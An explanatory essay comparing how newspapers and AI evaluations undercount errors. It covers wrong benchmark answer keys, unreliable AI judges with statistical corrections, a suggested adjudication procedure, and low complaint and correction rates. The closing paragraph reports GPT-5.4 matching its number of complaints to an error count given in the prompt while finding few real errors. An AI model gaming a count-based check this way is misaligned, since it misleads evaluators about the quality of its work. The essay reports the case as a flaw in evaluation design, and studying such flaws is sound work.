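Reporters over 35 conceded 40 percent of sources' claims of error, while younger reporters conceded 14 percent. Tillinghast reasons that if the sources had simply been mistaken, all groups of reporters would have disagreed with them about equally often, and concludes that there were probably more errors than reporters admitted. If the younger reporters had conceded as often as the older ones, reporters and sources would have agreed on 80 errors, or 0.30 per story.

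That calculation assumes that both groups faced equally good complaints, and Tillinghast doesn't show whether the older reporters faced more objective complaints. Each reporter had only about four claims to answer, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the gap. Reporters who had worked for three or more papers also conceded a third as often as those who had worked for one or two, which is hard to explain by experience.

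Reporters who rejected a complaint usually attributed it to the source's involvement or interests. In 44 such cases, about 60 percent of the reporters said the source was too involved to see the events clearly, and just under 40 percent thought the source might have a pet project to promote. Reporters were not neutral about their own work either, but in the examples from Tillinghast's other paper, they conceded nearly all the factual errors about the source or information the source had supplied, so those complaints deserve the most weight.

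An outsider could have settled some of the published disputes. One story said a quarantine prohibited moving elms into the affected area, and a tree specialist objected that it also prohibited moving them within the area or out of it. The reporter dismissed this as "semantics", but a gardener who relied on the story could have broken the rules by taking an elm home. An outsider could have checked the quarantine order to see who was right, which was probably the specialist.

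In another story, a physician explained that babies need seat belts because a baby's head is "so much larger than the rest" of its body. He had meant larger in proportion. The reporter said the statement came "directly from my notes", and the physician accepted that the wording might have been his fault. If so, the statement would pass an audit that checks whether a story matches what the source said, but fail one that checks whether it is true.

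Sometimes neither side was clearly wrong. A public works director told a reporter that new reservoirs would be ready in late September. The reporter wrote "this summer", and a city councilman complained that they were due in the fall. Autumn begins around September 22, so who was right depends on the exact day. Printing "late September" would have avoided the argument.

Disputes about numbers should be easier to settle, because anyone with the figures can redo the sum. But a reporter's confidence may be a poor guide to who is right. For a study published in 2003, Maier gave a mathematics test to journalists at the Raleigh *News & Observer*. They said they felt deeply inadequate at mathematics, but according to *sorry wrong number* in Columbia Journalism Review, Maier said most of them did fairly well. Rhodes Journalism Review reports that those who had studied journalism at university scored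 lower and felt less confident than colleagues who had studied other subjects. Neither account covers disputed errors, but a reporter who feels hopeless at mathematics may well concede that a correct figure is wrong.

### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

A model can't dispute its marks, so an error in a test's answer key remains until someone looks for it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. The researchers at first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems than it had. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so a few errors in the answer key would have changed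 the result noticeably.

After the final runs, the researchers also found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use. They changed the answer key to accept the conventions the models had used.

These physicists could concede more easily than the San Jose reporters because they could check a disputed answer by redoing the calculation, which isn't possible in a dispute about emphasis. Their test also has some protection against the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer because it matches a wrong key. Most answers are numbers that nobody could guess, so a model would have to make the same error as the expert. However, the two calculations weren't always independent, because some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems. A true-or-false test has no such protection, because every wrong answer matches the key when the key is wrong.

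As models improve, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 5 percent of the keys are wrong and the test marks every answer to those questions as wrong. A model that fails 40 percent of the other questions is marked wrong on 43 percent of all questions, and wrong keys cause about an eighth of those marks. A model that fails 2 percent of the other questions is marked wrong on 6.9 percent of all questions, and wrong keys cause nearly three-quarters of those marks.

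Physics tests seem to have reached this stage. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 152 apparent model errors on three tests built from public sources. The auditors blamed the test or its grader for 148 of them and the model for four. Average scores rose by 46 percentage points after the researchers excluded flawed questions and fixed the grading. Faulty grading was the main problem on the two tests that graded answers by fixed rules instead of using an AI judge.

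*HLE-Verified* (2026) made similar corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions written by experts. The corrections raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average across the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. If scores on the other questions barely changed, about a quarter of the exam must have been faulty.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of the cuts were unrelated to wrong answers. For instance, they removed near-duplicates, including many of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When they began comparing sources, 1,218 questions remained, and they dropped 145 of these (12 percent) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They also corrected some answer keys and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range.

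These repairs raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then removed the easiest questions to keep the test difficult, and the score fell to 55.6. The model had scored 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so anyone comparing only the original and final scores would think the faults in the answer key had hardly mattered.

Choosing questions because models fail them can also raise the share with wrong answer keys. When several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that three leading models had all got wrong. Suppose 3 percent of questions have wrong keys, and all three models fail every one of those and 40 percent of the rest. Then about 7 percent of the questions that all three fail have wrong keys. Haas and colleagues rightly checked the sources after the first rounds of this selection rather than before.

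Accepting a range of numbers keeps nearly correct answers from being marked wrong, but it also lets some inexact answers pass. The original key listed 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A model answered 2,111,532, and the judge marked it wrong for a difference of 46 visitors. The new key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. This range is sensible if the test measures whether a model can give an approximate figure, but the question asks for the exact number, and an answer could now be off by 100,000 and still pass.

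Wrong answer keys can also change rankings. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,749 statements from 14 datasets, each with a label recording whether a given document supports the statement. They ran four AI models on the statements and looked for cases where a model disagreed with the label and three AI judges approved of its reasoning. People then inspected the 344 statements that met both conditions. The label was wrong for 117 of them, the model was wrong for 68, and 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a football article referred to "United" and the statement to the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United, so whether a marker accepted the statement could depend on knowing the nickname.

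After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. It had scored slightly higher than OpenAI's much larger o1 model, but after the changes it scored about four points lower.

### When human markers disagree

The people who decide whether an answer key is wrong also disagree. In the first round of inspection, Seo and colleagues' two markers gave matching answers for only 52 percent of the 344 statements, partly because the sample contained only disputed cases. The researchers went back over 171 of the statements to separate real ambiguity from the markers' mistakes.

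Agreement is higher on more ordinary samples. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, report a kappa of 0.81 between two people who marked 300 short answers to general questions.

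Statements extracted from longer answers were harder to judge in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers marked the same 300 claims without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. They agreed on 78 percent, but they would have agreed on about 56 percent by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. Both thought 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all.

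We can't calculate a comparable kappa for San Jose because the reporters saw only the statements that sources had complained about. Sources and reporters could disagree about most of those complaints and still agree about nearly everything in the newspaper.

Subjective claims don't always divide people as badly as they did in San Jose. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether AI models can verify claims in peer reviews of scientific papers. Its automated labels matched the consensus of human markers for 90 percent of 300 claims, and matched it about as often on subjective claims as on objective ones. One likely reason is that the markers followed written guidelines and, unlike the San Jose reporters, weren't judging their own work. But the paper acknowledges that people and models that follow the same guidelines may also share the same bias.

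### Mistakes by automated judges

Published rates of agreement between SAFE, the automated judge that searches Google, and human markers depend on which sources the humans could use. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, let three people use the whole internet to check 786 facts from biographies, and took the majority verdict as the truth. SAFE agreed with 84.5 percent of those verdicts, up from 72 percent in the original comparison, where people had used only Wikipedia. The automated version of FActScore, which uses only Wikipedia, agreed with 70 percent. The Wikipedia restriction on the human markers probably explains some of the difference between SAFE's two results, although the samples also differed.

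A judge can have a high agreement rate and still find no errors. If 10 percent of statements are wrong, a judge that passes every statement will agree with people 90 percent of the time, which is better than SAFE did. We need to know separately how often the judge flags correct statements and how often it passes wrong ones.

SAFE makes some of its mistakes while extracting facts from an answer, before it checks them. *VeriFact* (2025) had four people examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted, and they found 12.7 percent incomplete. In half of these, SAFE had left out a condition, so its own mistake could be counted as the model's error.

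The judge's instructions can matter even more. Valjakka and colleagues compared two standards for marking answers. One counts an answer as wrong if it contains anything the stored answer doesn't support, and the other only if it contradicts the stored answer or makes a specific false claim. The two standards give different results when a model gives the right answer and adds a true detail that the stored answer doesn't mention.

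The researchers had a person mark 900 answers by the second standard, and then had seven AI judges mark them under different instructions. The table shows how two of the judges marked 300 answers from the small model Mistral-7B. The person had marked 153 of these wrong and 147 correct, an error rate of 51 percent.

| Judge | Instructed to flag | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers passed | Error rate reported |
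|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Anything unsupported | 144 | 0 | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | Contradictions and falsehoods | 40 | 17 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anything unsupported | 28 | 18 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Contradictions and falsehoods | 24 | 20 | 52% |

GPT-5.4 seems to have taken the first instruction literally and flagged almost every answer. Claude Opus 4.7 marked much the same way under either instruction. Both were leading models at the time, so a capable judge won't necessarily apply the standard the researcher intends. The judges did no better overall when Valjakka and colleagues spelled out the second standard in more detail.

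A judge can also get the right error rate by luck. With the more detailed instructions, the small model GPT-5-nano flagged 24 correct answers from another model, Llama-3-8B, and passed 24 wrong ones. These mistakes cancelled out, so the error rate it gave for Llama-3-8B exactly matched the rate from human judgments, although 48 of its 300 verdicts were wrong.

Haas and colleagues found a low-effort way to identify the kinds of response a judge grades unreliably. They had the judge grade each response ten times, with a setting that made its verdicts more variable, and then read the responses whose verdicts varied most. These included correct answers with extra information, near misses on numbers, and polite refusals. The method can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time.

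### Correcting an error rate for the judge's mistakes

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true error rate from the one it reports. The method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted to AI judges, uses four quantities:

- p is the true share of statements that are wrong.
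- q is the share that the judge flags.
- se, the judge's sensitivity, is the share of wrong statements that it flags.
- sp, its specificity, is the share of correct statements that it passes.

The judge's flags consist of the wrong statements it catches and the correct ones it flags by mistake:

q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also does, gives the correction:

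p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Lee and colleagues apply the same formula to the share of correct answers, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. A reader who uses their figures here has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a judge flags 10 percent of statements, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7 percent. In a set of 1,000 statements, about 67 would be wrong, and the judge would catch 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 933 correct statements, so nearly half of its 100 flags would be false.

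If the true error rate is lower, the judge looks worse. At 2 percent, 20 of the 1,000 statements are wrong, and the judge catches 16. It also flags 5 percent of the 980 correct statements, which is 49. Three-quarters of its 65 flags are false, and it reports an error rate of 6.5 percent, more than three times the true one. The table gives results for the same judge at other error rates.

| True error rate | Error rate reported | Share of flags that are false |
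|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 75% |
| 6.7% | 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |

At a true error rate of 20 percent, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out, and above that it reports too few errors. If a model halved its error rate from 2 to 1 percent, the reported rate would fall only from 6.5 to 5.75 percent. A judge that was adequate for the models of a few years ago may therefore be useless for measuring a very accurate model.

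The correction makes the result less precise, because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have checked. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of statements in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong statements in the human-checked sample. With 400 statements in the test and 100 correct and 100 wrong statements in the checked sample, the estimate of 6.7 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of 6.6 percentage points. The uncorrected estimate of 10 percent has a smaller margin, 2.9 points, but is biased.

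Checking 400 correct statements instead of 100 would reduce the 6.6-point margin to 4.8. Checking 400 wrong statements instead would barely change it, because most statements in the test are correct and the judge's behaviour on those affects the margin most. Lee and colleagues suggest checking a small sample first and using it to decide how many more of each kind to check.

The formula can also give a corrected error rate below zero, as it would if this judge flagged 4 percent of statements. That can happen by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the judge's specificity on these statements is higher than 0.95.

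Using one set of figures to correct several models' error rates is risky for the same reason. Under the second standard, Valjakka and colleagues' counts give GPT-5.4 a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.73 on Mistral's answers, and 0.85 and 0.91 on Gemma-2-9B's. Correcting Mistral's reported error rate of 59 percent with the Gemma figures would give 65 percent, which is further from the human figure of 51 percent than the uncorrected rate.

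The denominator of the formula, se + sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct and wrong statements equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions, where one judge had a J of 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Fiedler found that using the same se and sp for different models could produce a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Researchers can address this by checking a separate sample of each model's answers and reporting J for each. If J is close to zero, no correction will help much, and the researcher needs a better judge.

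### An adjudication procedure

The evidence from San Jose and from AI tests suggests a procedure like this for deciding disputed statements:

1. Before marking starts, write down what counts as an error. Say whether a statement has to match the reference material or be true, how close a number must be, and whether the answer may include true details that the key lacks.
2. Collect the statements that the judge flagged, or a random sample of them, and add a random sample of those it passed. Mix the two groups, and hide the judge's verdicts and the names of the models.
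3. Have two people check each statement separately, with the whole answer in front of them. They mark it wrong, correct or undecided, and note the evidence they used.
4. Ask anyone with first-hand knowledge, such as the author of the question, for evidence, but don't let them decide.
5. Give disagreements about facts to a third person. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, or the disagreement is about judgement, record the statement as disputed.
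6. If the answer key turns out to be wrong, correct it and mark every model's answer again.

In Seo and colleagues' study, markers read the AI model's reasoning before deciding whether the label was wrong. That saves time, but a fluent argument might sway their decision. Amatya and colleagues hid the verdicts, which is safer.

Researchers are most likely to skip the sample of passed statements, since nobody has complained about those. But rechecking only the flagged statements can never raise the error rate. For the judge that flagged 100 of 1,000 statements, rechecking all 100 would confirm about 53 errors and give a rate of 5.3 percent, which is too low because the judge also passed about 13 wrong statements. If the researchers also recheck 200 of the 900 passed statements, they should find about three errors. Scaled up to all 900, that makes 13 or 14 errors and brings the overall rate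 to 6.7 percent. Because this estimate relies on only three errors, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 5.8 to 9.2 percent. If two people each check all 300 statements at four minutes per statement, the average in Seo and colleagues' study, they will need 40 hours in total.

Even a low error rate among unflagged items can add up to many errors, because most items are unflagged. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious items in AI tests. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the rest. In a set of 10,000 items with 500 flagged, those rates would give 405 faulty items among the flagged and 285 among the rest. Seo and colleagues rechecked only the statements that models had disputed, so their figure of 117 wrong labels is a minimum.

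Checking both the claims a judge accepts and the claims it rejects can change a result a great deal. When Amatya and colleagues' two markers agreed, they upheld 97 percent of the automated judge's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. On biographies by a small Llama model, the judge had found support for 35 percent of claims on average. Applying the audit's rates to both groups would raise that to about 57 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the audit combined claims from several models and the two rates leave out claims on which the markers disagreed.

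Those disputed claims should stay in the published result. Suppose that, of the 100 statements the judge flagged, the checkers agree that 48 are wrong and 42 are correct, and can't settle the other 10. Adding the estimated 13 or 14 errors among the passed statements gives an error rate of about 6.2 percent if none of the disputed statements are wrong, and about 7.2 percent if all of them are. The same calculation for San Jose gave 0.16 to 0.74 errors per story, and most of that range came from complaints about judgement that a third person could not have settled by looking something up.

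## Why corrections and complaints undercount errors

The San Jose reporters learned about the errors in their stories because a researcher had asked sources to look for them. Normally a newspaper learns of a mistake only if a reader, a source or a colleague notices and reports it, and the public learns of it only if the paper prints a correction. In 2007 Scott Maier presented a study of how many errors newspapers correct.

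### Ten newspapers and 23 corrections

Maier took ten of the newspapers from his survey with Meyer and searched for corrections to every story in which a source had claimed an objective error. According to the magazine Slate, he started with 3,600 stories, and about 69 percent of the sources replied. They claimed 2,615 objective errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9 percent, and no newspaper corrected more than 4.2 percent of its stories with claimed errors.

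That correction rate is a share of flawed stories, although Poynter describes it as a share of errors. The average flawed story had 2.1 errors, so if each correction fixed only one, the papers corrected 0.9 percent of the errors.

| What happened | Stories | Share of flawed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Source claimed an objective error | 1,220 | 100% |
| Source told the paper | 130 | 10.7% |
| Source told the paper, and it ran a correction | 4 | 0.3% |
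| Source didn't tell the paper, but it ran a correction | 19 | 1.6% |

Most errors dropped out at the first step, because only about one source in nine complained. Nearly all the rest dropped out at the second. The papers corrected 3.1 percent of the stories that sources had complained about and 1.7 percent of the others. Complaining may have helped more than those figures suggest, or not at all, since four corrections out of 130 gives a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 7.6 percent. (Newswatch reports that 98 percent of the errors sources complained about went uncorrected, but 4 out of 130 makes it 97.)

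We estimate that the papers' failure to act on complaints mattered more than sources' failure to complain. If all 1,220 sources had complained and the papers had responded as they did to the 130 who actually complained, they would have run about 38 corrections. If they had instead corrected every story that drew a complaint, they would have run 149. Encouraging people to report errors would therefore have achieved little unless the papers also changed how they handled the reports.

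Many sources who kept quiet thought the error too small to matter. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that others told him a correction would do little to set the record straight, or that the newspaper might retaliate. Some may not have known whom to contact. Porlezza and colleagues report that the German researcher Barbara Baerns found similar reasons why sources rarely challenge a misquotation, including apathy, anxiety and a belief that complaining isn't worth the trouble.

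Most American editors and reporters believe that a correction "always" follows a detected error, according to survey research that Maier cites. They could sincerely believe this if they never hear about most errors and reject many of the complaints they do get. Some complaints also get lost. In 2009 the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few from 2004. Reporters have little reason to follow up on these requests, because correcting their mistakes makes them look worse than colleagues who don't.

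Maier took the sources' claims as true, which probably makes the correction rate look too low. In San Jose, reporters accepted 46 percent of the objective errors that sources claimed. If only 46 percent of Maier's 1,220 stories really contained an error, and all 23 corrections were to those stories, the correction rate would be 4.1 percent. That is roughly twice Maier's rate, but about 24 of every 25 flawed stories would still go uncorrected.

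Many of the errors were also minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and Maier doubts that correcting every one would be desirable. The study can't show whether papers fixed the important ones. Corrections seemed more common for serious errors, front-page stories and stories with many errors, but with only 23 corrections, these differences could be due to chance. Maier also couldn't tell whether officials and activists who regularly deal with the press had more success getting corrections than ordinary people did.

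A search for corrections also misses errors that newspapers fix in other ways. Scott Rosenberg, who created the error-reporting site MediaBugs, told Poynter that editors who think they got a story wrong sometimes run a follow-up that changes the account without admitting a mistake. And corrections seldom deal with what a paper left out. The *Lexington Herald-Leader*, one of Maier's ten papers, made an exception in 2004, when it published a clarification regretting that it had neglected to cover the civil rights movement about four decades earlier.

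### When a rising count is good news

The number of corrections a paper prints depends on how many errors it makes, how many of those it hears about and how many of those it agrees to correct. Suppose a paper publishes 1,000 flawed stories a month, hears about 10 percent of them and corrects a fifth of those, so it prints 20 corrections. If it later cuts its flawed stories to 800 a month, but hears about 20 percent of them and corrects half of those, it prints 80. Someone who saw only the corrections would think the paper was publishing four times as many flawed stories.

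The *New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. Between those years it began printing a toll-free number and an email address for complaints. In 2007 its public editor, Clark Hoyt, was alarmed that the paper had corrected 269 misspelled names by early August, but Slate argued that the number reflected rigor, not carelessness. More rigorous correction seems to me a likelier explanation for the increase since 1982 than a ninefold rise in errors, though only an audit of stories from 1982 and 2004 could settle the question.

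In 2008, National Public Radio (NPR) adopted a stricter policy on finding and correcting mistakes, and in one month it posted nearly as many corrections as in the previous two years. That more than twentyfold rise in the monthly rate was too sudden to be explained by reporters becoming more careless. In 2018, NPR was posting about 100 corrections a month, and its standards editor set out to halve the number of monthly mistakes by October. BTPM's *Plan To Reduce NPR Corrections Misses Target* (2018) reports 89 corrections that September. A newsroom can meet such a target by making fewer errors or by correcting fewer of them, and the monthly total would look the same either way.

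Porlezza and colleagues found that Swiss and Italian newspapers had no corrections columns. Counting published corrections would therefore have shown zero errors, yet sources claimed factual errors in more than half of the newspapers' stories.

### How often users notice and report a false answer

A news source usually knows the truth already and can recognize an error in a story, whereas a chatbot user has to suspect that an answer is false. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including only 13 percent who said they always did, while 24 percent said they rarely or never checked. One respondent explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

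People described these habits themselves and may have overstated how careful they are. Even careful people can check the wrong answers. In the same survey, 11 percent said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which won't catch a plausible mistake about an unfamiliar subject. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes students who caught obvious errors in familiar subjects but missed subtle ones in harder or less familiar subjects. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14 percent of participants couldn't say whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

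*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) compared users' reactions with the facts in a small sample of 50 conversations. The AI made factual claims in 12 of them, and 9 of those 12 had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Two users preferred the answer with the most mistakes. An expert on Italian comics caught the model inventing things, but another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. A count of user complaints would have missed some of the real errors and might have included a complaint about an accurate answer.

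People who notice an error don't always report it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google programmers and an AI coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The programmers used the buttons on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6 percent), and in 2 percent of conversations. In about 8 percent of turns, an AI model detected signs of pleasure or annoyance, mostly annoyance, in what the programmers typed next. They apparently often complained to the assistant without using the buttons.

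Users of another tool rated its answers more often. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions about scientific literature, reports 2,433 ratings for 30,200 questions, or about 8 percent. Of those ratings, 85 percent were thumbs-up, so only about 1.2 percent of questions received a negative rating. In the 383 neutral or negative comments the researchers read, the most common complaint was that an answer lacked detail, followed by incorrect or missing references.

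We can't compare these percentages with the 11 percent of news sources who complained. Maier's figure is a share of stories with a claimed error, while the AI figures are shares of all answers or conversations, most of which may have been fine. A thumbs-down also measures dissatisfaction, and as Nam and colleagues point out, a user may be annoyed by a correct response or pleased with a subtly wrong one. To find the share of false answers that users report, a company would have to check a random sample of answers for errors and then look up which of the false ones users had complained about, which none of these studies did.

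Some chatbot users, like some newspaper sources, don't report errors because they expect it to do no good. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that corrections often failed to bring a chatbot back to what they wanted, and one said that after two or three attempts it began repeating its earlier answers. When people were under deadline pressure or little was at stake, they passed on its output with little checking.

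### What happens after a complaint

When a newspaper corrects a sentence, anyone can look up the old version and the new one. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so after a company stops one false statement, the model may produce a different one about the same person.

The American activist Robby Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. Two months later, an employee who had tried to help wrote that she had not succeeded. Starbuck's lawsuit, as summarised in Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI tools made between August 14 and October 17, 2025, after two letters to Google's legal department. One of them, that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, appears four times in two weeks. The court let the case proceed in July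 2026. At that stage it had to assume that his allegations were true, and it made no finding that they were, though Google does not argue that the statements are accurate.

We can't tell from the court's opinion whether Google fixed the original error. The 2025 statements differ from the 2023 one, Bard had become Gemini by then, and the court hadn't seen the letters, so it didn't know which statements the complaints were about.

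Other errors were also only partly fixed. In January 2026, after a *Guardian* investigation, Google removed its AI summaries for two searches about the normal range for liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary. Google disputed the investigation and told the *Guardian* that the vast majority of its summaries were factual, according to Search Engine Journal. Google also said it had acted quickly to fix a false claim about Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google. But PPC Land found that a search on November 11, 2025 still produced a statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

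ASIS International (2026) reports that two Munich publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in 2026 about an AI summary that wrongly linked them to fraud, and that Google left it uncorrected. In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to a regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the data, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations*.

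We can't tell from these cases how often companies fix reported errors. Someone whose complaint succeeds has little reason to sue, so court records contain mostly complaints that failed. Deccan Herald counted at least six American defamation cases over AI output in two years, many of which alleged that the false statements continued after a warning. Chatbots must have given far more false answers about people in that time, and the people who sued are unlikely to be typical.

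A company could check whether it has fixed an error by saving each reported question with the answer and the model version. When it releases a fix or a new model, it would ask both the old and new versions the original question and, say, nine rewordings, ten times each. If the false claim appeared in 60 of the 100 old answers and 3 of the 100 new ones, the fix mostly worked. If the company asked only the original question, it could mistake a block on that exact wording for a fix. OpenAI's measure of how often GPT-6 Astra repeats errors that users flagged is close to this test, but a model can avoid repeating those errors and still make a new false claim about the same subject.

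### Public lists of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers who mostly submit news articles, listed 1,460 incidents by the spring of 2026. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI models to pick incidents out of the news, listed 9,218 by then. Both counts come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

An incident reaches a list of AI incidents only if someone detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it. The list's editors or software must then find the report and decide that it fits their definition. If each of these six steps lost half of the remaining incidents, 1.6 percent would reach the list, close to Maier's correction rate. The real losses are surely much larger for ordinary false answers, because journalists don't write about a chatbot that gets a date wrong.

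An incident's recorded date and count can also differ from when and how often the errors occurred. The OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), its entry on the Starbuck case, has the date of the July 2026 ruling, although the false statements date from 2023 and 2025. The entry counts as one incident. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced a figure of 2,843,917 users who had been given false statements about him. Google calls the figure unreliable because it came from the chatbot.

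Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading a trend in such lists can be. They studied conversations in which American users raised suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. These are failures of conduct rather than factual errors, but counting them poses the same problem. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers found one individual case in the OECD list for 2024 and three for 2025. From ChatGPT's published rates and estimates of chatbot use, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But total conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 to 33 percent while the number of listed cases tripled. The estimates are rough, since they assume that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, but even large mistakes in them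 wouldn't make the list a good guide.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention can also raise the count. Familiarity may lower it as editors lose interest in routine failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the number of reports attached to an incident doesn't even measure media attention well, because one keen volunteer often submits many reports about the same incident.

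Company reports don't fill the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that figures such as the number of accounts a company bans partly reflect how much it spends on detection, as NPR's corrections did. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, but it could check only whether a filing disclosed the relevant type of risk. It also had to leave out OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company except Alphabet but didn't make such filings. European law requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain AI systems, but it doesn't require them to publish those reports, and most false answers wouldn't qualify as serious.

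### Errata for faulty benchmarks

A benchmark's errata list undercounts errors in the answer key, just as a newspaper's corrections column undercounts errors in its articles. In the 10,000-item example based on Land's audit, errata drawn only from the items flagged as suspicious would list 59 percent of the faulty items.

The people most likely to report errors in an answer key may report only those that lower scores. Developers have a reason to complain when their model loses a point for a correct answer, but little reason to when it gains one for a wrong answer. Corrections that depend on complaints will therefore tend to raise scores, unless researchers also recheck answers marked correct. If researchers don't re-mark older models, a new model marked with the corrected key will seem to have improved on them more than it has.

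### Estimating the errors that nobody reports

One way to estimate how many errors a checker misses is to plant some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text, then asked AI systems to review the papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, including a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

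The share of planted errors that a checker catches estimates its sensitivity. If it catches 71 percent of them, and people confirm that it also found 50 genuine errors, the texts probably contain about 70 genuine errors (50 / 0.71), so it missed about 20. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 62 to 79 percent, which gives a total between 63 and 81 genuine errors.

The confirmation step is essential. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and most didn't match any planted error. Some of those probably pointed out real flaws and others were false alarms, but Litvak didn't check which were which.

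Planted errors must also be about as hard to find as the real ones. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one commercial review tool caught 35 percent of planted errors about experiments but only 10 percent of errors in reasoning. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of planted wrong numbers and 10 percent of planted omissions, and finds 18 real wrong numbers and 8 real omissions. Dividing each count by its own catch rate gives 20 wrong numbers and 80 omissions, or 100 errors. A researcher who planted equal numbers of both kinds and used the overall catch rate of 50 percent would estimate only 52. Litvak suggests estimating each kind separately but adds that this fails for any kind of error the checker never catches, because a count of zero stays zero when scaled up.

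Researchers who test an error checker with planted errors shouldn't tell it how many there are. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gave AI models the true number of errors in a passage. GPT-5.4 adjusted its number of complaints to match the prompt, so its score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

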